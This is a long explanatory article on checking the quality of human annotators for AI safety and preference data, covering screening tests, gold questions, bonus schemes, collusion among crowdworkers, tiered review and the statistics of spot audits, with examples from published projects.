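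Zhang and colleagues spent $514, or about $43 per qualified worker, but the first stage paid only $1 for about half an hour of work. Paying $15 an hour for both stages would have cost about $160 per qualified worker, before platform fees. With a 6% pass rate, finding 200 annotators would take more than 3,300 candidates.

These tests are unusually well documented. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers that used people to evaluate longer AI-written text, all from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 22% reported any procedure to ensure annotation quality, such as training, a test or a pilot study, and 6% reported filtering the data, for example with attention checks. The researchers counted any mention, however brief. Some studies surely included checks that their papers didn't mention, so these figures may understate how much checking took place.

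A larger survey suggests that screening of crowd workers has become more common. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Among tasks with crowd workers, the share with screening rose from about half before 2022 to roughly two-thirds from 2022 on. The share of all tasks with screened crowd workers fell from 24% to 18%, because the use of crowd workers fell much faster, from 47% to 25% of tasks. The survey defined screening broadly, counting even a simple limit on where workers lived.

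### Platform filters compared with real tests

Crowdwork platforms let researchers filter workers before any test, usually by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that customers accepted. These filters take almost no researcher time, and many projects use them. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), which evaluates charts and other visualizations, required workers to have an approval rate of at least 97% and between 100 and 10,000 approved projects.

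A high approval rate doesn't show that someone is careful. All 200 candidates in the test by Zhang and colleagues had a rate of at least 99%, and 62 of them failed the attention check. The researchers didn't reject anyone's work, so those 62 presumably kept their high rates. If other customers are equally lenient, careless workers can keep a rate of 99% for years.

To compare filters with tests, Zhang and colleagues gave a new summary-rating task to their qualified workers and to 276 others who had passed only the basic platform filters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.53 among the eight qualified workers who finished and 0.08, barely better than chance, among the others. The qualified workers also had more practice, completing 30 batches each while the others averaged two, so the test may not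 explain the whole difference. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that filters alone are inadequate for difficult judgments.

Amazon gives "Master" status to workers it considers especially reliable. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* at first required this status, but dropped the requirement because Masters cost more and their work wasn't significantly better. It kept the requirements for a 99% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks.

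Filters still save money on tests by removing the worst accounts. But they can exclude good people who are new to the platform, and a long record of tagging photos is weak evidence that someone can recognize a dangerous medical answer. For safety work, a loose filter followed by a good test is probably better than a strict filter on its own.

### What a pass cannot show

People can pass honestly and then stop trying. One worker who passed Zhang and colleagues' first stage submitted most of the later batches in less time than it takes to read the article. Removing this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* guarded against such problems by excluding anyone whose ratings drifted too far from everyone else's, even if they had passed the test. Large projects may have to remove many people this way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*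 (2025), which describes a large set of preference labels from several countries, removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple checks during the work.

A pass also provides little evidence of how well an annotator judges harms that the test left out. *SafeTutors* tested its crowd workers on ten conversations, each labeled with one of 11 broad categories of risk, so every test left out at least one category.

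A total score can hide this kind of gap even when every category appears. Suppose a 31-item test includes four questions about self-harm, and a candidate gets all four wrong and everything else right. The candidate still passes with a score of 27. Researchers can set a minimum score for each serious harm, but four questions are too few to measure someone's skill. Ten questions on each of six harms would lengthen the test to 60 items and two hours. A better compromise might be a short general test, followed by a separate one for annotators assigned to a high-risk subject.

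A pass also doesn't prove that people will label correctly when the task changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues compared their qualified workers with experts on 50 questions from the later task. The correlation was 0.03, with a margin of error so wide (−0.61 to 0.65) that the true figure could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The workers had learned to agree with each other, but the researchers couldn't show that the workers agreed with experts. The researchers suggest checking correctness in the second stage too, which had measured only stamina and agreement.

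Finally, an online test doesn't show who took it, or with what help. For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), annotators had to answer seven of ten background questions correctly before rating a video about a research paper. The instructions told them to rely only on their own knowledge, and they had to acknowledge this before continuing. That may discourage honest people from looking things up, but it won't stop someone who asks a chatbot or pays a friend to take the test. Researchers can compare each person's test score with their accuracy in the first week of work. A small drop is normal, because ordinary items are less clear-cut than test items, but a drop from 95% to 60% is a good reason to test the person again on a video call.

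## How do hidden test questions track annotators during the work?

Gold questions are items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. Researchers use them to keep a running estimate of each annotator's accuracy. The estimate works well for catching people who guess, but it is a poor measure of how well annotators judge borderline harm, because the most reliable gold questions have answers that hardly anyone disputes.

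An attention check is a cruder test than a gold question because it tells the annotator which option to pick. People who click without reading will often miss the instruction, but anyone who reads it will pass, even if they have badly misunderstood the safety guideline. A chatbot can also follow the instruction. The question about leftover rice could be used unchanged as a gold question, and the annotator would need to know about the toxin to answer it. Adding a sentence such as "Please select answer A" would turn it into an attention check that the annotator could pass without knowing anything about food poisoning.

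### From hidden questions to a running score

Annotation software can insert the questions and keep the score. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the manual for one such tool, gives example settings with one gold question every 20 items and a minimum accuracy of 70%, which the software starts to apply after ten gold questions. The calculation is simple:

accuracy = gold questions answered correctly / gold questions answered

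At 300 labels a week, an annotator would reach the tenth gold question about two-thirds of the way through the first week. A score on ten questions is still very rough, since someone who picks between two answers by coin toss has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. The manual offers its numbers as examples and gives no evidence that they work better than others.

The same manual describes attention checks that appear every ten items. The annotator gets a warning after two failures and loses access after five. Researchers can also set a minimum response time, such as three seconds, and the software fails any faster answer, even a correct one.

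As in a screening test, an annotator who marks everything harmless can score well if few of the gold questions are harmful. Making half of them harmful would expose this annotator, but it would also make the gold questions easier to spot. For example, an annotator might see 300 ordinary items a week, of which 30 are harmful, plus 20 gold questions, of which ten are harmful. One in four harmful items would then be a gold question, compared with one in 28 harmless items. An annotator could take care only with items that looked harmful and rush through the rest. It may be safer to keep the mix closer to normal and track the share of harmful gold questions that each annotator catches over several weeks.

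Potato can also create gold questions automatically by adding an item to the gold set once three annotators have given it the same label. This saves researchers time, but as with any answer key from crowd workers, a shared misreading can become the official answer. The software doesn't count labels from automated tools toward this agreement, because tools that rely on the same reference data can make the same mistake.

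Gold questions don't work for demonstrations, which have no single correct wording. Potato can instead record how an annotator typed an answer and flag signs such as a large block of pasted text. Its manual warns against automatically rejecting work based on these signs, since dictation and assistive technology can produce similar ones.

### What to do about a low score

By default, Potato grades gold questions silently and gives researchers a list of low scorers. The researchers should then check which questions people missed, because if most annotators miss the same one, its answer key may be wrong or the guideline unclear.

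Sometimes the task itself needs rewriting, because removing the lowest-scoring annotators would leave a confusing question in place. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) piloted a single broad question about hostility to immigrants for a dataset of German TikTok comments, and kappa was only 0.175. They then split the task into two questions, one asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and the other asking whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

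If one annotator keeps making the same mistake, a short explanation may fix it. Potato can show the correct answer and an explanation right after the mistake, but this reveals which items are gold questions. Researchers who want to keep the gold questions secret can explain the mistake later, with new examples.

When researchers remove an annotator, they also have to decide what to do with that person's earlier labels. When Potato blocks an annotator for failing attention checks, it keeps their finished labels unless the researchers choose to discard them all. If the annotator produced 1,200 labels and got 70% right, keeping them all leaves about 360 wrong labels in the data, while discarding them all loses about 840 correct ones. If the annotator did well for months and then stopped trying, researchers can discard only the work since the last good score.

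### What makes a good gold question

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold question should have a highly certain answer and look like the ordinary items.

Certainty matters because a disputed question does little to separate careful annotators from careless ones. If 60% of careful annotators prefer answer A, a careful annotator will match a key of "A" 60% of the time, and someone tossing a coin will match it 50% of the time. If 95% prefer A, the difference grows from 10 points to 45. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, estimates how many ordinary labels an expert would need to check to tell whether one annotator was working carefully. On three of four preference datasets, where many choices were close, the estimate was roughly 100 to 500 labels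 per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions.

Hidden test questions need to look like ordinary ones because annotators who can spot them can try hard only on those questions. Their score is then a poor measure of the rest of their work.

To find suitable items cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model that someone has already trained. If p is its predicted probability that people would prefer the first of two answers, the certainty is:

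certainty = 2 × |p − 1/2|

Two equal scores give a certainty of 0, a two-point lead gives 0.76, and a lead of about nine points gives very close to 1. The researchers rank all items by certainty and take the top ones. They recommend between a few tens and about a hundred gold questions.

In tests of this method on six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the existing label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of items in most datasets. That agreement is high, but even a few wrong answer keys can make a good annotator much more likely to fail. Suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time and needs at least 16 correct answers on 20 two-option gold questions. This annotator fails 4.3% of the time if all the keys are correct, and 23% of the time if two are wrong.

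A reward model can also give a wrong answer high confidence. If earlier annotators consistently chose the friendly advice about reheating rice, a reward model trained on their labels might put that item near the top of the list, with the dangerous answer marked as correct. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the reward model's selection, which seems essential for safety work.

### Realistic questions compared with instructed ones

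Liu and colleagues tested realistic gold questions with 90 annotators on Prolific, using pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. For 45 annotators, these were realistic gold questions on which a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to pick. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 for getting both test questions right.

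The researchers then compared people who passed with people who failed, using their accuracy on the other seven questions:

| Test questions | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated the two groups better, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the groups was 4.1 points wider with these questions, less than a third of one question out of seven. If nine of the 45 annotators in each condition failed, the margin of error on the 4.1-point difference would be roughly ±14 points.

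The instructed questions may also have been unusually confusing. The researchers chose the required answer at random, so it sometimes contradicted the main task. One question required annotators to select an answer that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, although their main task was to choose the safer answer. A careful annotator could have failed the check by choosing the safer answer.

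"Accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset's existing labels. The researchers also limited the seven ordinary questions to pairs on which another reward model gave the existing label a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore suggests that easy gold questions can predict performance on other fairly easy questions, but it doesn't show whether they predict performance on hard ones.

### How often a good annotator fails by chance

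A strict weekly cutoff will remove many good people if a project lasts long enough. Suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time, answers 20 gold questions a week, and must score at least 80%. They fail if they get five or more wrong:

P(fail) = the sum, for every k from 5 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k) = 4.3%

The chance of failing at least once in ten weeks is 1 − 0.957^10, or about 36%. In a team of 200 such annotators, the rule would flag eight or nine people in a typical week and about 71 at least once in ten weeks, even though all 200 would be working at the same standard.

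Pooling several weeks of answers makes a wrong flag much less likely. Over four weeks the annotator answers 80 gold questions, and the chance of scoring below 80% falls to 0.2%. If researchers check the latest four weeks every week, starting in week four, the chance of wrongly flagging this annotator during the first ten weeks is at most 1.5%.

Researchers can also calculate a confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit the score reasonably well. For 15 correct answers out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 53% to 89% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. An annotator with that score could be getting almost half of all items wrong or only about one in nine, so the score is a poor reason to remove someone. With 20 questions, the whole interval falls below 80% only if the annotator gets 12 or fewer right.

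The next table compares three rules. The last two columns show how often each rule catches a poor annotator who is right 70% of the time and one who answers by coin toss.

| Rule | Annotator with 90% accuracy flagged within ten weeks | Poor annotator caught at first check | Coin-tosser caught at first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% in one week | 36% | 76% | 99% |
| Below 80% over four weeks | at most 1.5% | 97% | almost 100% |
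| 12 or fewer right out of 20 in one week | 0.4% | 23% | 87% |

The four-week rule is accurate but slow, since someone labeling by coin toss could deliver 1,200 labels before the first check. It makes sense to combine it with the rule in the last row. A score of 12 or lower would pause someone's work right away, and a low four-week score would lead to a closer look. Because even a good annotator can have a bad month, someone should read a few of their ordinary labels before removing the annotator.

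### Why annotators drift toward the pass mark

Researchers can also attach money to the score. Suppose annotators earn a $20 weekly bonus if they get at least 16 of 20 gold questions right. An alternative is to pay $1 for each correct answer. The average bonus depends on accuracy as follows:

| Annotator's accuracy | All-or-nothing bonus | $1 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $12.59 | $16 |
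| 85% | $16.60 | $17 |
| 90% | $19.14 | $18 |
| 95% | $19.95 | $19 |
| 100% | $20.00 | $20 |

Under the all-or-nothing bonus, improving from 80% to 85% is worth about $4 a week, but improving from 95% to 100% is worth only five cents. Careful work is tiring, so an annotator who knows the rule has good reason to ease off once they are well above the threshold.

Adding gold questions can make it less risky for annotators to reduce their effort. If the weekly bonus requires a score of 80% on these questions, an annotator who is right 85% of the time gets it in 83% of weeks with 20 questions and 93% of weeks with 100, because bad luck matters less with more questions. Annotators can therefore let their accuracy fall closer to 80% without losing much money.

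Liu and colleagues calculated that if annotators never changed their effort, the variance in pass-or-fail results due to luck would shrink exponentially as the number of gold questions, n, increased. But annotators do adjust, so a company that wants a certain level of quality has to keep moving the pass mark closer to that level as it adds questions. The variance then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 20 to 80 questions reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. In the removal example, where effort stayed fixed, the same increase reduced wrongful failures by a factor of about 20.

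In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of pay by how much a company loses because it can't observe quality directly. With n test questions, the loss under an all-or-nothing bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. They proved that no other payment scheme shrinks the loss faster, and their simulations showed the same pattern.

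These results come from a model in which annotators dislike uncertain income and choose their effort to suit the contract. Neither paper compared the two kinds of pay on real workers. The formulas also describe how quickly losses shrink as the number of questions grows, so they don't show which scheme is better with only 20 questions.

According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, one reason to keep a pass mark is that it lets the company control minimum quality more clearly than steadily rising pay does. A team could combine the two by setting a low minimum score for staying on the project and paying a bonus that rises with scores above it. Annotators would then have a reason to improve beyond the minimum, and one unlucky answer would cost them $1 instead of $20.

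### When workers recognize the questions

A bonus also makes it more profitable to spot the gold questions. At $15 an hour, an ordinary two-minute item earns 50 cents, while a correct gold question in the example above earns an extra dollar.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that workers who cooperate can identify gold questions even if the questions look ordinary. Gold sets are small because experts have to prepare the answers, so the same gold questions go to many workers, while each ordinary item goes to only a few. If enough workers share what they have seen, they can spot the repeated items.

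Under the default settings of Figure Eight, a crowdwork platform, gold questions could receive far more judgments than ordinary items. Workers began with ten gold questions, and one in every ten items after that was also gold. Three workers judged each ordinary item. In a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold questions, if each worker completed nine pages of ten items after the opening quiz, the average gold question would receive about 14 judgments.

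Checco and colleagues simulated the attack using records from a real project with 230 workers. If everyone took part, the simulated workers could ignore about half the questions and still keep their accuracy on the gold questions above the 70% cutoff. The researchers expected the time savings to be negligible if only a tenth cooperated.

Real people behaved better in a separate experiment. When a tool marked every gold question, workers spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the others. Average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. The workers knew they were in an experiment and that the researchers had supplied the tool, so people might behave differently with a tool of their own.

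Checco and colleagues considered several defenses:

- A larger gold set makes each question appear less often, but it is expensive. They estimated that going from 4.4% to 12.4% gold questions would add 54% to the cost of one project.
- Keeping the same workers for longer reduces the number of entry quizzes and therefore the repetition. It also gives people time to get better at the task.
- Software can generate many versions of a gold question. This works only if the versions are different enough, and designing them takes time.
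- Researchers can look for people who agree with others on gold questions but not on ordinary ones. Workers could defeat a simple version by agreeing on a rule, such as always choosing the first option.
- Researchers can look for suspiciously fast answers. This may punish honest people who are simply quick.

Showing the least-used gold questions first barely helped in the simulation, and neither did collecting more labels for each ordinary item.

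If 200 annotators each answer 20 gold questions a week, a set of 200 questions would last ten weeks without anyone seeing the same question twice. If three researchers each spend two minutes reviewing every candidate question, and half the candidates have a clear enough answer to keep, building the set would take 40 hours of researcher time. Paying the annotators to answer the questions would cost about $2,000 a week at $15 an hour. Researcher time is harder to expand than the annotation budget, but 40 hours every ten weeks is manageable for three people.

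### Easy gold questions and borderline harm

Highly certain gold questions, like the unanimous items in a qualification test, are easier than much of the work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimated that most choices in a PKU preference dataset were close to evenly split, which makes them very different from a gold question with a certainty near 1.

In the TikTok study, agreement varied within a single task. Annotators agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was hostile (0.43 to 0.49). Pairs of annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on clear-cut subjects but only 56% to 69% on the most contested ones. Hakimi and colleagues found that an independent expert who relabeled 120 comments agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators had been unanimous.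 If researchers chose only unanimous comments as gold questions, they would mostly test annotators on easy comments.

Suppose an annotator labels 300 safety items in a week, 20% of them borderline, and gets 98% of the clear items and 60% of the borderline ones right. They will score about 98% on easy gold questions, but their overall accuracy will be about 90%. About 24 of their 29 mistakes will be on borderline items. Another annotator who is equally accurate on clear items but gets 80% of the borderline ones right would make about 17 mistakes and have the same gold score.

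Researchers can narrow this gap with questions that are difficult but have a settled answer. The rice question is one, because many people will get it wrong but its answer is a matter of fact. Another is how to rate a polite refusal to a vicious request, if the guideline clearly says to judge only the model's response. A reward model's confidence is a poor way to find these questions, since it tends to favor items that most people get right. Researchers or subject experts have to write them, and should record the reason for each answer so they can explain it to anyone who objects.

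Other borderline items, such as those asking whether a refusal is too curt, have no settled answer, so they don't belong in the gold set. Researchers can still show an annotator the same item twice and see whether their answer changes.

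## How do reviewers and spot audits let a few researchers check hundreds of workers?

Gold questions test annotators only on items with known answers, so somebody has to read the labels on everything else. With tiered review, researchers only have to check a sample of each finished batch. A random sample of 100 labels catches most batches that are clearly below standard, but it is a poor way to find rare harms, so researchers have to look for those deliberately.

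### From the annotator to the researcher

In a full system of tiered review, a label can pass through four groups of people:

| Who | What they see | What they can change | What they send back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The item and the guideline | Their own label, until they submit it | Questions about unclear items |
| Reviewer | The item and the annotator's label | Individual labels | Corrections, with reasons |
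| Vendor's quality team | Whole batches, and scores for annotators and reviewers | Who works on the project, and whether a batch is ready | Extra training for workers, and open questions for researchers |
| Researcher | A sample of the finished batch | The guideline, and whether to accept the batch | Decisions on unclear cases, and rejected batches |

Suppose an annotator prefers the friendly but false advice about reheating old rice. A reviewer who knows about the toxin changes the label and explains why. If 15 annotators make the same mistake, the quality team tells the researchers, who add a line about food safety to the guideline and decide whether to recheck older labels on the subject.

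This system has a large wage bill but takes little of the researchers' time. If 200 annotators produce 60,000 labels a week and spend two minutes on each, they work 2,000 hours, which costs $30,000 at $15 an hour. If reviewers need one minute to check each label, checking them all takes another 1,000 hours a week, enough work for 25 full-time reviewers. At $20 an hour, that adds $20,000 a week. Reviewing one label in five would take five reviewers and cost $4,000 a week.

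Reviewers also make mistakes. If 85% of the labels are right and reviewers fix half of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 92.5%. If they also wrongly change 2% of the right ones, it rises only to 90.8%. If they wrongly change 10%, it falls to 84%, which is worse than having no review. Researchers can find out which is happening by keeping the original labels and reading a sample of the ones that reviewers changed.

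### How Safe RLHF accepted or rejected a batch

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, describe a complete review process for safety labels. Their annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A local data company recruited and managed the annotators, keeping 70 of about 200 candidates after a test. The labels then went through these steps:

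1. When an annotator finished a batch, it went automatically to the company's quality team.
2. The quality team reviewed the batch, using standards from the researchers.
3. The researchers checked a sample of at least 10% of the batch.
4. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels in the sample. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection.

The quality team also collected annotators' questions and discussed them with the researchers in frequent meetings, which were sometimes daily.

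Dai and colleagues did not ask for 100% agreement because annotators couldn't realistically reach it and the data company couldn't afford to try. They also worried that demanding it would introduce the researchers' own biases into the data.

Requiring two people for a rejection makes sense because one researcher's opinion is an unreliable standard. In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed them. An audit is therefore fairer if researchers discuss a disputed label before counting it as an error.

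The 90% bar in *Safe RLHF* was probably more lenient than it looks. Annotators agreed with each other only 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. But two annotators who each match the same answer key on 90% of items must agree with each other on at least 80%, because each differs from the key on only 10%. So the researchers probably didn't compare raw labels with answers they had chosen in advance. The quality team may have corrected many labels first, or the researchers may have approved each label that seemed reasonable. The figure's name, "approval rate", fits the second explanation. If so, a score of 90% meant that the researchers could accept nine labels in ten, though they might have chosen differently.

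A batch can also fail because of the question annotators were asked. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference instead of separate rankings, the approval rate fell from at least 90% to below 80%, and agreement between annotators fell to 61.7%. Many of those batches would have failed the usual standard, but sending them back would have done little good because annotators would still have had to decide for themselves how much harm to accept in a helpful answer.

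### How many labels researchers need to read

Suppose researchers would agree with 85% of the labels in a batch if they read them all, and the bar is 90%. If they read 20 labels, they accept the batch when they agree with at least 18:

P(accept) = the sum, for every k from 18 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(20 − k) = 40%

The next table shows the effect of larger samples, assuming two minutes per label. The last column shows how often researchers would reject a good batch.

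| Labels read | Researcher time | Batch with 85% agreement accepted | Batch with 95% agreement rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 40% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 22% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2.5% | 0.1% |

A sample of 100 labels seems like a sensible default. Checking 100 instead of 20 takes less than three extra hours and cuts the chance of accepting the bad batch by three-quarters.

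These percentages depend almost entirely on the number of labels in the sample, and very little on the share of the batch sampled. A 10% rule therefore gives weak protection for a batch of 200 labels, with only 20 checks, and wastes time on a batch of 10,000, with 1,000 checks. It also becomes impractical as a project grows. Reading 10% of 60,000 weekly labels would take 200 hours, more than three researchers work in a week. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, and reading a tenth of them at the same pace would take about 4,700 hours.

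Three researchers with 20 hours a week between them could read 600 labels in that time. They could divide the week's work into six batches of 10,000 labels and read 100 from each.

Large batches can hide a bad annotator, though. Suppose 20 annotators each contribute the same number of labels to a batch, 19 of them are right 95% of the time, and one guesses and is right half the time. The batch is 92.75% accurate and will usually pass. Researchers should therefore total each annotator's audit results over several weeks, as well as scoring the batch. Large batches are also harder to reject. Relabeling 10,000 items costs about $5,000, and a team with a deadline may be tempted to find a reason to accept them.

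A bad batch can also pass on a later attempt. If a vendor keeps resubmitting, unchanged, the batch with 85% agreement, and researchers draw a new sample of 20 each time, the batch has a 79% chance of passing within three attempts. With samples of 100, the chance is 27%. Researchers could reduce this risk by requiring a list of changes with each resubmission and reading more labels the second time.

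Even a small audit can change how a team divides its annotation effort. Meta's researchers compared 180 demonstrations that people had written for Llama 2 with answers from a model trained on such demonstrations. To their surprise, the model's answers were often about as good, so they put more of their annotation effort into preference labels. They also found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, which is a good reason to audit each vendor separately.

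### Finding harm that occurs in one label in 200

Random samples often miss rare problems. Suppose one item in 200 is harmful, so a week's 60,000 items include 300 harmful ones, and annotators wrongly mark 90 of these as harmless. A random sample of 600 items will contain about three harmful ones, and has about a 40% chance of containing none of the 90 mistakes.

Researchers can't detect the problem from the agreement rate either, since it could be 99.5% even if annotators missed every harmful item. To find just 20 harmful items, researchers would have to read a random sample of about 4,000, which would take 133 hours.

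Targeted sampling is much more efficient. Suppose researchers use a list of suspicious words to select 2,000 items, and these include 240 of the 300 harmful ones. If they read 600 of the selected items, they will see about 72 harmful ones and 22 of the annotators' mistakes in the same 20 hours.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used a similar method to find violent passages in fan fiction. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, found that the word "sliced" was a strong sign of injury if the text nearby mentioned a weapon such as a sword but no food such as bread. They used rules like this to choose their initial training set, and about 10% of its passages described an injury, compared with 2.4% in a later set chosen without the rules. Redwood used the rules to decide which passages to label, but researchers could use similar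 ones to decide which finished labels to audit.

Researchers can also look for labels that contradict each other. For example, an annotator might mark instructions for locking a sister out of her phone as unsafe and a harmless prank as safe, but then choose the instructions as the better answer. Software can find every such case without taking any of the researchers' time. Meta excluded these comparisons from Llama 2's safety data because it believed people would also prefer safer answers. But this check can't find harm that the annotator didn't notice. Annotators marked both answers as safe in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons, so a missed harm there would not have produced a contradiction.

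A targeted search also misses harms that its designers didn't think of. In the example, 60 harmful items contain none of the suspicious words, so researchers who read only the selected items will miss them. It makes sense to keep part of the audit random, perhaps 150 of the 600 labels. The random part also gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, which the targeted part can't do because it deliberately contains a larger share of difficult items.

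### Checking labels when a single failure matters

Ziegler and colleagues needed unusually accurate labels because they were trying to build a classifier that almost never failed to block a sentence introducing an injury into a story. They chose this task partly because people without special training could recognize most failures.

More than 100 people labeled passages for the project. The researchers gave them a document of difficult cases and a precise definition that counted an injury only if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Annotators had to label ten gold passages correctly to show that they understood the task, and the researchers audited some of their later work.

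Most training passages (89%) received only one label. When labels for a passage conflicted, the researchers used a label from Redwood's own staff if there was one. Otherwise they used the most common label, or the more cautious one in a tie. They also treated "unsure" as "injury" during training because they preferred blocking a harmless sentence to missing a harmful one.

They checked the test data more thoroughly. Two people labeled every passage, and a more trusted auditor settled the disagreements. The annotators disagreed on 391 of about 100,000 ordinary passages (0.39%), and on 351 passages (10.2%) in a set that people had written to fool the classifier. If each passage took two minutes, the auditor would have needed about 25 hours to review all 742 disagreements, compared with more than 3,300 hours to read every ordinary passage.

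Double labeling saves a lot of expert time, but it can't catch a mistake that both annotators make. The ordinary test set contained 2,447 known injuries. If each annotator independently missed 5% of injuries, both would miss about six. The true number could be higher, because both annotators are more likely to miss an injury if the wording is subtle. The different versions of the classifier missed only two or three of the known injuries, so a handful of unnoticed labeling errors could matter as much as the failures the researchers were counting.

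The same method would be harder to use for ordinary safety labels, because people disagree about them far more often. If two annotators disagreed on 30% of 60,000 weekly items, the auditor would have to settle 18,000 of them, which would take 600 hours a week. A team could reserve double labeling for self-harm, weapons and other subjects where a mistake would be especially serious.

### Anthropic's lighter approach

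*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a very different approach at Anthropic, where researchers read samples of what annotators wrote to the model and kept working with people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They did not filter annotators by the quality of their labels.

The researchers checked annotators' writing rather than their labels because writing was simpler and more intuitive to judge, and because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better at choosing between answers. They mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller one with stricter checks.

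This approach took little researcher time because a few people did most of the labeling. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the researchers evaluated only the most productive workers, about 20 people who had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Similarly, 25 people provided more than 95% of Redwood's labels. If 20 people do most of the labeling, 600 checks a week allow 30 for each of them, compared with three each for 200 equally active workers. This is a major advantage of hiring a few full-time annotators instead of many occasional ones.

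Annotators and Anthropic researchers agreed on about 63% of 320 comparisons, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor, though they suspected that these comparisons were harder than average. In the summarization project, annotators had agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons.

Labels like these can still train a useful reward model if the mistakes are random. If each annotator has a 63% chance of choosing the better answer to a certain kind of question, the majority of 101 independent labels is right more than 99% of the time. A reward model can benefit similarly by learning from many related comparisons. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, which is consistent with training having averaged out some of the annotators' mistakes. Stiennon and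 colleagues found a smaller effect when they took the most common answer from three annotators, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

Averaging doesn't help if most people make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer with a fake link, the majority of 101 labels will be wrong about 98% of the time. Collecting more labels would make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

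The lighter approach therefore works better for learning which answers people like than for applying a safety policy. A company that wants to know whether users prefer brief or detailed answers needs the annotators' own preferences. But to apply a rule that a model should never recommend a dangerous dose of medicine, it needs to check that annotators can recognize such a dose.

### How review goes wrong

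A reviewer may approve whatever the annotator chose. People in Wu's experiment wrote fluent reasons for answers they had rejected, and a reviewer who sees the annotator's label first could just as easily find a reason to accept it. Hiding the label until the reviewer has made a choice would prevent this, but it takes longer, so a team might do it for one item in ten. Researchers can also plant labels they know are wrong. If a reviewer approves 12 of 20 planted mistakes, their approval is weak evidence that a label is correct.

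Paying reviewers per item can encourage them to approve labels they should correct. Suppose a reviewer earns 50 cents per item, approving a label takes 30 seconds, and correcting one with an explanation takes three minutes. The reviewer earns $60 an hour by approving everything and $10 an hour by correcting everything. Hourly pay removes this incentive, unless managers judge reviewers by how many items they finish.

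Time pressure is common in data work, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of 160 workers surveyed, 69% had to meet average time targets, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. One former worker on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. The organizers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covered many kinds of data work besides safety annotation and didn't report separate results for reviewers.

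Guidelines can also change as they pass from one group to another. Redwood's annotators were supposed to have an "unsure" option, but a miscommunication with the vendor left it out of the ordinary test set. If this can happen with a three-option question, it can easily happen with a long safety policy. A fact-checker in the union's report described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, wasting hundreds of hours of work. A reviewer using an outdated version may change a label that was right under the current one.

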